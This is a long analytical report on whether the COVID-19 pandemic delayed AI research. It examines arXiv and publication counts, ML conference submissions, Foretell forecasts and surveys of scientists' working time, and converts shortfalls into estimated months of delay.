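# AI progress during the COVID-19 pandemic: did a global crisis slow capabilities or safety work?

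## What a pandemic slowdown of AI would look like

The COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, borders and factories across much of the world between 2020 and 2022, in the middle of a long period of rapid growth in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers were training ever larger models with ever more computing power. Whether the pandemic slowed that growth matters beyond those years because some people who study the risks of advanced AI expect that a global catastrophe would delay it. On that view, a catastrophe would be terrible but might give safety work (research and policy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) time to catch up with capabilities work (research and engineering that make those systems able to do more).

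In the first summer of the pandemic, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) listed things that might happen before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The list includes a global pandemic, along with nuclear war and volcanic eruptions. Kokotajlo thought that such a catastrophe might slow research and other projects, though it could also draw attention to projects that help people deal with it. He called the list a brainstorm and his probabilities hasty guesses.

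A catastrophe that slows AI progress gives safety researchers extra time to catch up only if it slows their work less than it slows capabilities work. If both stop for six months and then resume where they left off, safety researchers are as far behind as they were before. Checking whether the pandemic gave them extra time therefore requires looking at both kinds of work.

The pandemic is evidence about only one type of catastrophe, which this report calls a non-destructive crisis. It disrupted people, trade and money but left machines, buildings and recorded knowledge intact. A large nuclear exchange would be a different type of catastrophe because it would destroy many of these too.

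### The shock of 2020 to 2022

Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. By April most large economies had some form of lockdown. Governments barred most foreign travellers, consulates stopped issuing many visas, and universities sent their students home. The International Monetary Fund puts the fall in world output for 2020 at about 3 percent, far deeper than the fall in 2009 during the financial crisis. The World Health Organization estimated in May 2022 that 14.9 million more people died over 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

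Governments introduced very large stimulus programmes, and central banks cut interest rates to near zero, which later helped push investors towards technology companies. Vaccination began in December 2020, and many countries relaxed their rules during 2021. By then there was a worldwide shortage of computer chips, which lasted into 2022. China kept its strict controls longest, until December 2022. In the spring of that year, it locked down Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, for about two months.

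Almost everything an AI laboratory owns came through the pandemic unharmed. Data centres kept running, and researchers could reach code, datasets, published papers and trained models from home. Most of the people who died were old, while most AI researchers are young. Machine-learning experiments also don't need wet laboratories, field sites or patients, so the field had less to lose from closed buildings than biology or medicine did.

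### Four inputs to AI progress

A forecasting report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated the chance of AGI by a given year from the time people have spent trying to build it, the number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power they use. To study the pandemic's effects, it is more useful to divide the inputs to AI progress into researchers' time, ideas, computing power and money.

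Researchers' time was the input to AI progress that lockdowns affected immediately. People fell ill, looked after children whose schools had closed, or lost weeks to moving their work home. Some also gained hours because they no longer commuted or travelled.

The spread of ideas is harder to track. Ideas spread through papers, which continued during the pandemic, but also through conferences, visits and new colleagues, which the pandemic stopped. In *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field*, published in July 2020, Tim Hwang, a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected that fear of travel might reduce attendance at the main machine-learning conferences even after lockdowns eased. He also expected that visa limits would make it difficult for students and researchers to move between universities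 and companies in different countries (Hwang, 2020). Papers that researchers would have written together if they had met are missing from later years' counts, but nobody can identify them.

Computing power depends on chips from a few factories and on data centres that workers have to build on site. Closing a factory or port doesn't stop the machines already running, so a disruption in 2020 would show up as fewer new machines in 2021 or 2022.

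A pandemic could either reduce or increase the funding that pays for AI's other inputs. Hwang worried that the recession would force companies, universities and funders to consider favouring techniques they could apply quickly over speculative research, or even cutting research and development altogether. But a pandemic also creates customers for AI, such as drug companies looking for treatments and employers who want machines because they can't catch a virus.

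### From a shortfall to a delay

Suppose the pandemic made some measure of AI activity lower in 2020 than it would otherwise have been. The argument about extra time depends on how many months this delayed the measure in reaching a given level, and the percentage shortfall means little by itself.

The comparison needs a counterfactual trend, meaning the path that the quantity would have taken without the pandemic. Nobody can observe it, so analysts usually estimate it by extending the path from before 2020. If the quantity grows by a constant factor every year, as many measures of AI roughly do, then a value that lags the trend by *d* years is smaller than the trend value by the growth factor raised to the power *d*. Solving for *d* gives:

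delay in years = log(trend value / observed value) / log(yearly growth factor)

Take an imaginary count that stood at 1,000 in 2019 and had been growing by 50 percent a year. Its trend value for 2020 is 1,500. If the observed value is 1,350, a tenth below trend, the delay is log(1,500/1,350) / log(1.5), which comes to 0.26 years, or about three months. The same shortfall means something quite different for a quantity that grows at another speed:

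| Yearly growth | Delay if the value is 10% below trend | Delay if the value is 50% below trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7 months | 3.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| Fourfold | 4 weeks | 6 months |

If a quantity quadruples every year, falling to half its expected value puts it only six months behind. When growth is this fast, a dip that looks dramatic on a chart may represent only a short delay.

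A one-off delay and a slower rate of growth can look alike in a single year's figure. After a one-off delay of three months, progress stays three months behind its old path. If growth instead falls from 50 to 40 percent a year and stays there, the delay is about two months after the first year, four after the second and six after the third. If people later make up the lost progress, no delay remains. Telling these cases apart takes several years of data, but the longer the series, the more it reflects events other than the pandemic.

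Real measurements also scatter. If the imaginary count strays by 10 percent from its trend even in quiet years, nobody can tell a three-month delay from ordinary variation. Three months is then the measure's detection limit, the smallest delay it can reveal, and a flat result shows only that any delay was shorter than about three months. For a noisier quantity, the limit can be so high that a flat result is almost useless. Suppose the training compute of record-setting models (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them) grows fourfold a year but typically lands anywhere within a factor of three of the trend. A single model could then be more than nine months late without looking unusual.

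Besides scatter in the data, the choice of what to count can determine whether a measure shows a rise or a fall. Fortune (2021) reported that investors worldwide put a record of more than $40 billion into AI start-ups in 2020, citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index. ABI Research, a market-research firm, counted $15 billion for the same year, down from $22.7 billion in 2019, and named COVID-19 as the main cause of the fall. Because the two sources point in opposite directions, an analyst who saw only one would feel sure of the trend but could easily be wrong.

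The pandemic could also have had lagged effects, which appear in output only a year or more after the disruption that caused them. A paper that came out in the summer of 2020 mostly reported work from before the lockdowns. A doctoral student who could not get a visa that autumn would have published in 2022 or later. Good figures for 2020 are therefore weak evidence that the pandemic did no harm, and the later years deserve at least as much attention.

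But the later years contain more confounders, which are other changes that happened at the same time and could explain the result. Stimulus and low interest rates are obvious examples. Another is the success of large language models after OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, which gave companies a reason to spend more on AI regardless of the pandemic. Such confounders can hide a real slowdown, since the pandemic may have delayed AI progress by several months while something else sped it up by as much.

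### Three scenarios from July 2020

Hwang described three ways the pandemic might affect machine-learning research and named in advance the figures that would point to each. This makes his post more useful than most of the commentary from that summer.

The gloomiest scenario was a new AI "winter", a period in which funding and interest in AI collapse. Hwang reasoned that recent investment had depended on an economy rich enough to pay for speculative research. In a deep recession that money would disappear, and the numbers of AI publications, new co-author pairs and machine-learning job postings would all fall.

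He also considered a scenario in which the total amount of research hardly changes but its topics do. The signs would be smaller shares of papers on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error, then a costly and rather speculative line of work) and on the fairness of machine-learning systems, and fewer corporate press releases about AI ethics.

In the hopeful case, an AI "spring", the virus would increase demand for AI in contact tracing, the search for cures, and businesses that automated to protect themselves from the next outbreak. Publications, job postings and the money AI companies raise would then increase.

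There was already some evidence for the first and last of these. In a mid-2020 presentation, PitchBook, a firm that sells data to investors, noted that COVID-19 was reducing the number of seed and early-stage AI deals. The presentation also included results from an April 2020 survey by the consultancy Bain on companies' plans to speed up automation because of the pandemic.

The scheme has weaknesses as a test. Hwang gave no thresholds, so it is unclear how far the number of papers would have to fall to count as a "winter". The scheme also has no scenario in which the pandemic makes no difference. Papers and job postings had been rising for years, and a continued rise would count as a spring even if they would have risen faster without COVID-19. Hwang also marked three of the indicators as pending (the co-author pairings and the shares of papers on reinforcement learning and on fairness),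 which left press releases as the only indicator for the reshuffled agenda.

### How the forecasts turned out

The indicators that were ready had matching questions on Foretell, a forecasting site that CSET ran. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains that Foretell was meant to link forecasts of near-term figures to larger scenarios that policymakers care about. Volunteers estimated the probability that a figure would fall within each range, and the site combined their estimates. Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose archive preserves the outcomes.

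Job postings point firmly to growth in AI during the pandemic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills* (2020) opened on 29 May 2020, when the outlook was poor, and forecasters ended with a 41 percent chance that there would be 35,000 postings or fewer in the third quarter. The labour-market data firm Burning Glass Technologies counted 39,364. When the question was repeated for the first quarter of 2021, forecasters gave an 11 percent chance to anything above 54,000, and there were 60,006 postings. Their forecast was too low again in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published* (2021), which covered the second half of 2021. They gave a 9 percent chance to a total above 130,000, and the total exceeded that. A posting shows that an employer wants to hire, not that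 a researcher is at work, and American employers of every kind were advertising heavily in 2021. Still, a collapse in demand for machine-learning skills would have been easy to see in these figures.

The funding question matches Hwang's indicator less closely, because Hwang had named the money that AI companies raise, while Foretell asked about all private technology companies in the United States. Those companies raised $59.0 billion in the second half of 2020, against an average forecast of $73.7 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2021). Although the total fell short of the forecast, monthly funding rose quickly, from $6.8 billion in July to $14.1 billion in September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2020). A narrower question on start-ups,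 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will U.S. tech startups raise* (2020), resolved at between $16 and $20 billion for the same half-year, the range forecasters had thought most likely. A year later the total for all private technology companies passed $100 billion, an outcome forecasters had given a 6 percent chance. Neither investors nor employers behaved as they would have in an AI winter, but interest rates were near zero, so this cannot show what the pandemic alone would have done.

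Evidence on the reshuffled agenda is thin. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. corporate press releases about AI* (2020), between 3 and 4.5 percent of American companies' press releases about AI in 2021 also mentioned ethics, bias or fairness. Forecasters had given a 63 percent chance of a higher share. Hwang's sign of this scenario was a decline, however, and the share could have risen and still fallen short of the forecast. Investment in AI for drug discovery is better evidence that priorities moved. Fortune put it at $13.8 billion in 2020, more than four and a half times the 2019 figure, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the magazine that the pandemic was part of the reason. Unfortunately, this scenario had the fewest working indicators, though it bears most directly on safety work. Funders under pressure could drop research on fairness or safety without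 any visible drop in total output.

Foretell also counted the papers posted under five AI-related headings on arXiv, the main online repository for preprints, which are papers that authors make public before or without peer review. For the third quarter of 2020, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) gives a total of 10,808, close to the crowd's average forecast of 10,793. The count showed no sign of an AI winter, but that quarter was too early to look for one, for the reason already given.

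In the second half of 2021 the count fell below 26,000. Forecasters had given this a 1 percent chance and considered 30,000 to 32,000 the most likely range (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021). The community on another forecasting site, Metaculus (2021), also overestimated. It expected 9,585 new arXiv papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, between January 2021 and January 2022, but there were 8,066, about 16 percent fewer.

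If the true trend for that half-year was 30,000 papers and the number of papers had been growing by 30 percent a year, the formula would give a delay of at least six and a half months. Both assumptions are uncertain, so I would not rely on that number.

The crowd's forecast is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the pandemic, because forecasters in early 2021 knew about the pandemic and had just seen a year of papers written under lockdown. If researchers stuck at home in 2020 wrote up old results faster than usual, the forecasters started from an inflated base, which would explain part of the 2021 shortfall. A delayed effect of the pandemic would look the same, since fewer experiments and new collaborations in 2020 would lead to fewer papers a year later. The number of papers also may not have fallen. Twice the count for the third quarter of 2020 is about 21,600, which leaves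 room for growth of up to a fifth.

Paper counts are also an uncertain guide to how much research companies do. *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) found that annual AI publications from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft stayed roughly level from 2013 to 2019, while their job postings for researchers with machine-learning skills rose more than sevenfold. The companies may have published a smaller share of their work, or each paper may have taken more effort. LinkedIn profiles suggest that the five companies had 27 percent more such researchers in June 2020 than in June 2019, a period that includes the first months of lockdown. Page and Heston compared only those two dates, so they could not tell whether hiring had slowed in the spring.

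## Counts of AI papers from 2019 to 2023

Two groups of researchers counted papers for all of 2020 and got conflicting results. One found that the number of computer science preprints grew slightly faster than expected, while the other found that the number of journal and conference publications on AI fell.

### Two counts for 2020

Casey, Mandel and Ray (2021), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity*, collected the records of nearly 1.5 million arXiv preprints. For each field, they fitted a straight line for long-term growth to the monthly counts from January 2015 to December 2019, plus a seasonal model because researchers post more in some months than in others. They extended both into 2020 to estimate how many preprints would have appeared without a pandemic. A different forecasting method gave nearly the same predictions.

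Computer science had 54,808 preprints in 2020, 24.3 percent more than in 2019. The model predicted 51,673, with a standard error of 4,047. The observed count was 0.8 standard errors above the prediction, which is unremarkable because, if the model is right, about one count in three will miss by more than one standard error. Computer science is much broader than AI, but the count for statistics, which includes some machine-learning papers, was also slightly above its prediction.

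The number of publications on AI and data science grew by 22.1 percent in 2019 and fell by 3.7 percent in 2020, according to Future Jobs Canada, a project at the University of Toronto. The project searched Engineering Village, a service that covers twelve databases of journals, conference proceedings, trade publications, patents and government reports, and then confirmed the trend in Web of Science, another large index.

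The 2020 total was about a fifth below a trend of 22.1 percent growth, which is equivalent to a 14-month delay under the delay formula. The arXiv count shows no delay. Random variation probably doesn't explain such a large difference between the two results.

### Why the counts disagree

The Toronto figure is hard to accept as a measure of research. Journal articles and conference papers usually come out later than preprints, so if lockdowns had cut AI research as deeply as the Toronto count implies, arXiv preprints should have fallen first and indexed publications later. Only the indexed publications fell, which suggests that publishing was disrupted more than research.

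Cancelled and postponed conferences could have lowered the 2020 count in engineering databases. A similar drop occurred on arXiv in lattice physics, a branch of particle theory. Researchers in that field post most of their preprints around December, as the proceedings of one yearly symposium. The organisers cancelled the 2020 meeting, no proceedings followed, and the field's count for the year fell by 19 percent. The leading AI conferences went ahead online, but engineering databases also cover many smaller meetings, which could more easily slip into 2021 or publish their proceedings late. AI researchers can still post preprints when a conference is cancelled or postponed.

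Journal counts give some support to this explanation. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), the number of AI journal publications rose by 34.5 percent from 2019 to 2020, much faster than the year before. If journal publications in the Toronto databases grew at a similar rate, conference papers must have fallen steeply for the total to drop below its 2019 level. However, the AI Index used different databases, so this is only an inference.

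Slow indexing may account for another part of the fall. The AI Index's *Research and Development* (2025) notes that databases sometimes take until mid-year to capture all of the previous year's publications. Future Jobs Canada quotes COVID-19 case totals that Canada reached in about June 2021, so the researchers may have run their searches before the 2020 records were complete. Web of Science would not have revealed the gap if its indexing was also late. But the delay would have to hide about a fifth of a year's papers to explain the whole shortfall, and the AI Index was already reporting strong growth in journal articles in March 2021.

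Lagged effects may also distort the preprint count, since Casey and colleagues think many preprints posted in 2020 came from projects well under way before the pandemic. But this can't explain why the preprint count conflicts with the Toronto count, because published papers describe even older work.

A rise in first-time arXiv authors could also have hidden a fall in output per person. Quantitative biology did see such a rise, where many new authors posted papers about the virus, but in other fields the monthly number of new authors stayed steady.

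Some of the Toronto drop may still be real. Researchers short of time may have skipped the minor conference papers that fill engineering databases while still posting their main results on arXiv. Both counts would then be accurate for the kinds of paper they cover, and the harm to AI progress would be smaller than the drop in publications.

### Infections and the fall in each country

Future Jobs Canada also broke the Toronto figures down by the country where authors worked. The researchers took the pattern as evidence that infections and lockdowns had disrupted AI research, noting that the fall was larger in Britain than in Canada, which had fewer cases. The table gives the growth in papers with at least one author in each country. The last column applies the delay formula, using each country's 2019 growth rate as its trend.

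| Country | Cases per 100,000 people | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2020 | Fall in growth | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 10,000 | 15.2% | -2.7% | 17.9 points | 14 months |
| United Kingdom | 6,761 | 17.9% | -4.9% | 22.8 points | 16 months |
| Canada | 3,723 | 19.0% | 1.3% | 17.7 points | 11 months |
| China | 8 | 27.9% | 1.5% | 26.4 points | 11 months |

China had by far the fewest infections but the largest fall in growth in papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that infections drove the decline. China's loss is no longer the largest when measured in months of delay, because its papers had been growing fastest and each month of lost growth represents more papers. But China still lost as many months as Canada, which had more than 400 times as many cases per person.

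The comparison changes somewhat for papers whose authors all worked in one country. Among these papers, Britain's growth rate fell the most, from 20.8 percent to -13.8 percent. China had the second-largest fall, larger than those in the United States and Canada, so the falls still don't match the pattern of infections.

Lockdowns are a more plausible explanation than infections, since the Chinese government imposed very strict ones early in 2020. But four countries with quite different outbreaks and restrictions all lost roughly a year of growth at the same time. Researchers in all four publish in many of the same journals and conference proceedings, and a disruption to those would produce this pattern even if no country did less research.

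### How long a delay the arXiv count could hide

The Toronto figure probably reflects trouble in publishing, so the arXiv count is the better evidence for 2020, although it is much less precise than it looks.

The 2019 count for computer science works out to about 44,100 preprints, so the model predicted a rise of about 7,600 for 2020. One standard error is 4,047 preprints, or about six months of growth at that rate. If the count had not grown at all in 2020, it would have been 1.9 standard errors below the prediction. The usual test treats anything within two standard errors as ordinary variation, so it would not have detected a whole year without growth.

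The actual count was higher than predicted, which rules out a delay that long. Suppose that without the pandemic there would have been about 59,800 preprints, two standard errors more than the model predicted. The observed count would then be about 5,000 short, which is a delay of nearly eight months at a growth rate of 7,600 a year. If the count would have been that high because the field was growing faster than the model assumed, the same shortfall would be a delay of about four months. The arXiv study is therefore consistent with anything from no delay to a delay of about eight months.

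Using a straight line may also make 2020 look better than it should. When a quantity grows by a steady percentage, its yearly increases get larger, so a line fitted to several years of growth will be too low by the end. The model predicted that computer science preprints would grow by 17 percent in 2020, which is too low if they had been growing at closer to 24 percent.

The repository's own listings for computer science allow a rough test. They run 7 or 8 percent higher than Casey and colleagues' counts, so the two series can't be mixed. *Article statistics for 2018* lists 38,163 articles and *Article statistics for 2019* lists 47,408, a rise of 24 percent. If the total had grown by the same number of articles in 2020, it would have reached about 56,700. The same percentage growth would have brought it to about 58,900. *Article statistics for 2020* lists 59,288.

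In 2020, the count of computer science papers was about three months ahead of a straight-line trend, but less than two weeks ahead of a trend that assumes steady percentage growth. The straight line overstates the lead, but neither trend shows a delay.

Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, and the listings also change. An older copy of *Article statistics for 2019* has 46,514 articles, about 2 percent fewer than the current copy. That difference equals about a month of growth at the rates of the time, so differences of a few weeks in this series are not meaningful.

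The monthly figures show little sign of a slowdown during the first lockdowns. The number of new articles was only 5 percent higher in May 2020 than a year earlier, but 41 percent higher in June, and growth over the two months together was 22 percent, close to normal. Casey and colleagues noticed a similar June spike in statistics and traced it to later deadlines at two conferences, including NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, which had moved its submission deadline from mid-May to early June. Growth was 21 percent in the first half of the year and 29 percent in the second.

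### Papers about the virus

Researchers could have maintained their total output while shifting their work from AI to the pandemic. Some of the growth in 2020 would then consist of papers that did little to advance AI.

Casey and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for words such as "COVID" and "lockdown". In quantitative biology, nearly 60 percent of the preprints posted in April 2020 contained at least one. In computer science, the share peaked that month at under 10 percent. The search would have picked up papers that mentioned the pandemic only as motivation, and many of the computer science papers it found were probably not about AI.

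Even a generous allowance for these papers changes the result little. Removing a tenth of all computer science preprints for 2020, which is more than the true share, leaves about 49,300, still 12 percent more than in 2019 and within one standard error of the model's prediction. At 24 percent annual growth, a 10 percent shortfall would be a nontrivial delay of about six months. The real diversion must have been smaller, because the share peaked below a tenth in April and was lower in other months.

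Nesta (2020), a British innovation foundation, looked at the citation records of AI researchers who had begun publishing on COVID-19. They had published more papers in recent years than other AI researchers, but their work was somewhat less likely to be cited. Some of these differences were not statistically significant. Those with fewer than ten total citations moved furthest from their earlier subjects. On arXiv, AI papers about the virus received 14 percent fewer citations than other AI papers.

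Most of the papers in Nesta's data had no citations, and citations are a poor guide to papers only months old. Still, the evidence suggests that the pandemic did not draw away a large share of the researchers whose work others were building on. Specialists in core AI who did contribute had to work on topics far from their usual ones, so many of them may have gone back to their earlier work after a paper or two.

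### Submissions to the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers send much of their best work to three yearly conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Submission counts show how many papers people finished by a fixed date, without the delays of indexing or printed proceedings. The website Paper Copilot has an unofficial tally for each conference.

The year in a conference's name can mislead, because authors submit papers months before the meeting. Submissions were due in September 2019 for ICLR 2020 and in early February 2020 for ICML 2020, before lockdowns outside China. Authors submitted to NeurIPS 2020 in June, in the middle of the first wave. The table lists the conferences in order of deadline, using the tally for NeurIPS and Paper Copilot's figures for ICML and ICLR.

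| Deadline | Conference | Submissions | Change from the previous year's conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ICML 2019 | 3,424 | +38% |
| May 2019 | NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | +39% |
| September 2019 | ICLR 2020 | 2,594 | +64% |
| February 2020 | ICML 2020 | 4,990 | +46% |
| June 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | +40% |
| October 2020 | ICLR 2021 | 3,014 | +16% |
| February 2021 | ICML 2021 | 5,513 | +10% |
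| May 2021 | NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | -4% |
| October 2021 | ICLR 2022 | 3,422 | +14% |
| January 2022 | ICML 2022 | 5,630 | +2% |
| May 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | 10,411 | +14% |
| September 2022 | ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | +45% |
| January 2023 | ICML 2023 | 6,538 | +16% |
| May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | +19% |

For deadlines up to June 2020, submissions to every conference in the table grew by at least 38 percent. From October 2020 to May 2022, none grew by more than 16 percent, and submissions to NeurIPS fell slightly in 2021. The October 2020 deadline was also the first for which most authors would have done most of their work after the lockdowns began. This slowdown is the clearest sign of a delayed effect of the pandemic in any of the paper counts.

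The slowdown is large when measured as a delay. If NeurIPS submissions had kept growing at their 2019 rate of 39 percent a year, there would have been about 18,000 in 2022. The actual number was 20 months behind that trend, and the same calculation puts ICML 18 months behind. But growth of nearly 40 percent a year cannot continue for long. If the trend instead assumes that submissions rise each year by the same number as in 2019, the delays are 13 months for NeurIPS and 8 for ICML.

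The counts from the three conferences are also not fully independent. The conferences draw on the same authors, who often revise a paper rejected by one and submit it to the next, so a shortage of new papers shows up at all three. Rule changes affect the counts too. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which may have taken a few hundred papers out of the main count.

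A burst of early write-ups in 2020 could explain some of the drop, especially since NeurIPS gave authors about three extra weeks that year. It could also explain some of the arXiv shortfall of 2021. But NeurIPS submissions did not return to their old path in 2022, as they should have if early write-ups were the cause. From 2019 to 2022 they grew by an average of 16 percent a year.

The number of published papers depends partly on how many the organisers are willing to accept, so it can rise even when submissions fall, as happened at NeurIPS in 2021. The conference accepted 1,899 papers in 2020 and 2,334 in 2021, a rise of 23 percent, because the acceptance rate went up from 20 to 26 percent.

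### The slowdown after 2020

Growth in preprints also slowed. *Article statistics for 2022* gives 70,084 new computer science articles, only 18 percent more than two years earlier, or less than 9 percent a year. This fits Foretell's arXiv count for late 2021, which was far below what the forecasters expected.

By 2022 computer science was behind either baseline, but the length of the delay depends heavily on which one is used. A straight line through the 2018 and 2019 totals would have reached about 75,100 articles, which implies a delay of six or seven months. Steady growth of 24 percent, which fitted 2020 so well, would have reached about 90,900, which implies a delay of 14 months. Nobody can know which path the field would have followed.

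The AI Index's broader counts also show weak growth in 2022, though its editors have changed data sources several times, so the editions can't be joined into one series. The AI Index's *Research and Development* (2024), which used data from CSET, counts about 88,000 AI publications in English and Chinese in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022. The number grew by an average of nearly 9 percent a year over that period, but by only 1.1 percent from 2021 to 2022. The following edition switched to another catalogue and counted only publications in English. Stanford HAI's summary of that edition, *Research and Development* (2025), reports that AI publications nearly tripled between 2013 and 2023, but a figure that covers a decade could easily obscure a slow year or two.

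The slowdown may have had causes unrelated to the pandemic. Submissions to NeurIPS had quadrupled between 2014 and 2019 as students and companies rushed into machine learning, and growth that fast could not last. Part of the earlier growth on arXiv also came from computer scientists starting to post preprints, and that growth has to slow once most of them do.

Other fields slowed too. New submissions to arXiv across all fields rose by 11 percent in 2019 but by only about 2 percent in 2021. Submissions in mathematics and physics fell slightly that year, though neither field had just had a boom like the one in machine learning. Within computer science, the main AI categories (machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics) all kept growing in 2021, while many smaller categories declined. This pattern fits a cause shared by all fields, such as the pandemic leading researchers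 to start fewer projects, better than it fits a cooling of interest in AI.

Growth returned later but probably did not fully make up the lost ground. The repository's *Annual Report 2023* records 208,493 new submissions in 2023, 33.6 percent more than in 2019. That averages 7.5 percent growth a year, below the pace before the pandemic, even though AI submissions were rising very quickly by 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success brought new people and money into the field, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rebound in AI papers was a recovery from the pandemic.

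Most of these figures are consistent with a delay of six months to a year in the output of AI papers by 2022, caused partly by the pandemic and partly by the end of a boom. The counts don't separate safety papers from the rest. They also don't weight papers by importance, even though a few large models did more to advance AI in these years than thousands of ordinary papers.

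## Surveys of scientists and studies of remote work

The paper counts suggest that AI research had fallen behind its earlier trend by 2022, but they cannot show whether the pandemic was the cause. Two surveys of scientists in the United States and Europe provide more direct evidence, because respondents reported how their own work had changed. By January 2021 their working hours were almost back to normal. But they had started far fewer new projects in 2020, and any resulting drop in papers would have come a year or more later, about when the AI counts were weakest.

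### Working hours in April 2020

Myers, Tham and colleagues sent out a short survey on 13 April 2020 for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (2020). Within a week, 4,535 principal investigators had completed it. These scientists lead their own research and mostly work at universities, and their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54.

Scientists lost more time for research than for any other work. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, a 2020 preprint by Myers, Tham and colleagues, reports that research time fell 24 percent, from 23.6 hours a week before the pandemic to 17.9 in April. Teaching hours fell by only 2 percent, as most universities had moved their classes online.

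Biochemists, biologists and chemists, who depend on laboratories, lost 30 to 40 percent of their research time. Computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and economists were among those who lost the least. Losses differed between fields by up to a factor of four, so if the worst-hit field lost 40 percent, the least affected lost about 10 percent, and computer science probably lost close to that.

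For most people, home life affected research time more than their scientific field did. Scientists with a child aged five or under lost 17 percent more research time than otherwise similar colleagues. About a fifth of respondents spent more time on research than before the pandemic. Nine in ten worked at institutions that had closed to non-essential staff, but the closures explained almost none of the differences in research time between respondents.

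Only 1.6 percent of the scientists who received the survey email answered it. The sample had larger shares of women and of parents of young children than a national survey of American doctorate holders. These groups reported the largest losses, so the averages may overstate the losses. The averages could also be too low, because the most overwhelmed scientists may have had no time to respond.

Myers and colleagues left out people at companies, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, which is a bigger problem for the AI question because these groups do much of the hands-on work in machine learning. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects* covers some of the younger researchers. Of the 797 who answered a question about research time, 42 percent had less than before the pandemic, 30 percent had more and 28 percent reported no change. In the mathematical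 sciences, the closest group to computer science, more people gained time than lost it, but the group included only 27 people.

### Fewer new projects

Most of the lost hours had returned by January 2021. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey that month with a new random sample. Together the April and January surveys cover 6,982 principal investigators, 2,447 of them from January. According to Gao, Yin and colleagues' preprint, *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), total working time was 13.8 percent below its pre-pandemic level in April and 4.3 percent below it in January. (Myers and colleagues give 11 percent for the same April drop of seven hours, apparently because they converted the survey's answer brackets into hours differently.)

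In the January survey, the share of respondents who reported starting no research projects rose from 8.9 percent for 2019 to 27.0 percent for 2020. About a third of respondents had worked on COVID-19 during 2020, and they started about as many projects as the year before. The others started 36.2 percent fewer, or about one fewer project per scientist. Their submissions fell by 14.8 percent and their publications by 9.0 percent. The losses were thus largest at the start of the research process, and these would take the longest to show up in paper counts.

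Computer scientists had avoided the largest losses of working hours, but their decline in new projects did not stand out from that of other fields. Gao and colleagues found little difference between fields after adjusting for personal circumstances and work on COVID-19. The only exception was biochemistry, where the decline was about 12 percentage points larger than average, with a standard error of five points. If the estimate for computer science was equally imprecise, the field's decline could have been nearly ten points smaller than average without the difference being statistically significant. Before the adjustments, the differences between fields were larger. Laboratory fields such as biochemistry and astronomy lost 38 to 44 percent of their new projects, and social scientists lost fewer.

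The decline was similar in size across fields that work differently, which points to a common cause. Gao and colleagues suggest several, including fewer in-person meetings, heavier teaching loads and the psychological strain of the pandemic, but they can't tell these causes apart with their data.

Publication records contain a weaker sign of the same loss. Gao and colleagues examined about 9.5 million articles and preprints from 2019 and 2020 and calculated the share of author pairs on each paper who had never published together before. This share rose by about 40 percent on papers about COVID-19 but fell by about 5 percent on all other papers. The fall in preprints was clearer in the second half of 2020, when more of the work dated from after the lockdowns. Hwang had named new co-author pairs as an indicator of an AI winter but had no figures for them. The 5 percent decline covers science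 as a whole, so it is only a rough substitute for a count within AI.

Memory could have exaggerated the fall in new projects. A scientist surveyed in January 2021 would easily remember the ideas from 2019 that had since grown into projects, while some ideas from late 2020 were still too new to count. A survey in any year might therefore show a decline, and Gao and colleagues had no earlier survey to compare with theirs. But faulty memory would not explain why women and parents of young children reported larger declines than other scientists, so part of the loss was probably real.

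### How much time was lost

The two surveys allow a rough estimate of how much working time the pandemic cost. If the loss shrank evenly from 13.8 percent in April to 4.3 percent in January, it averaged about 9 percent over nine months:

lost time = 9 months × (13.8% + 4.3%) / 2 = 0.8 months

This figure covers all work, including teaching and administration. There is an April figure for research alone, but no January one. If research time recovered in the same proportion as total time, it was still down about 7.6 percent in January. The table applies the same method to a field that lost only 10 percent of its research time in April, as computer science may have.

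| Kind of time | Loss in April 2020 | Loss in January 2021 | Total lost over nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 13.8% | 4.3% | 0.8 months |
| Research, average of all fields | 24.4% | 7.6% (assumed) | 1.4 months |
| Research, lightly affected field | 10% (assumed) | 3.1% (assumed) | 0.6 months |

These estimates assume that the respondents were typical, remembered their hours correctly and got as much done per hour as before. They leave out the first month of lockdowns, which would add 0.1 to 0.25 months, and everything after January 2021. A long second wave of school closures, for instance, would have raised the total.

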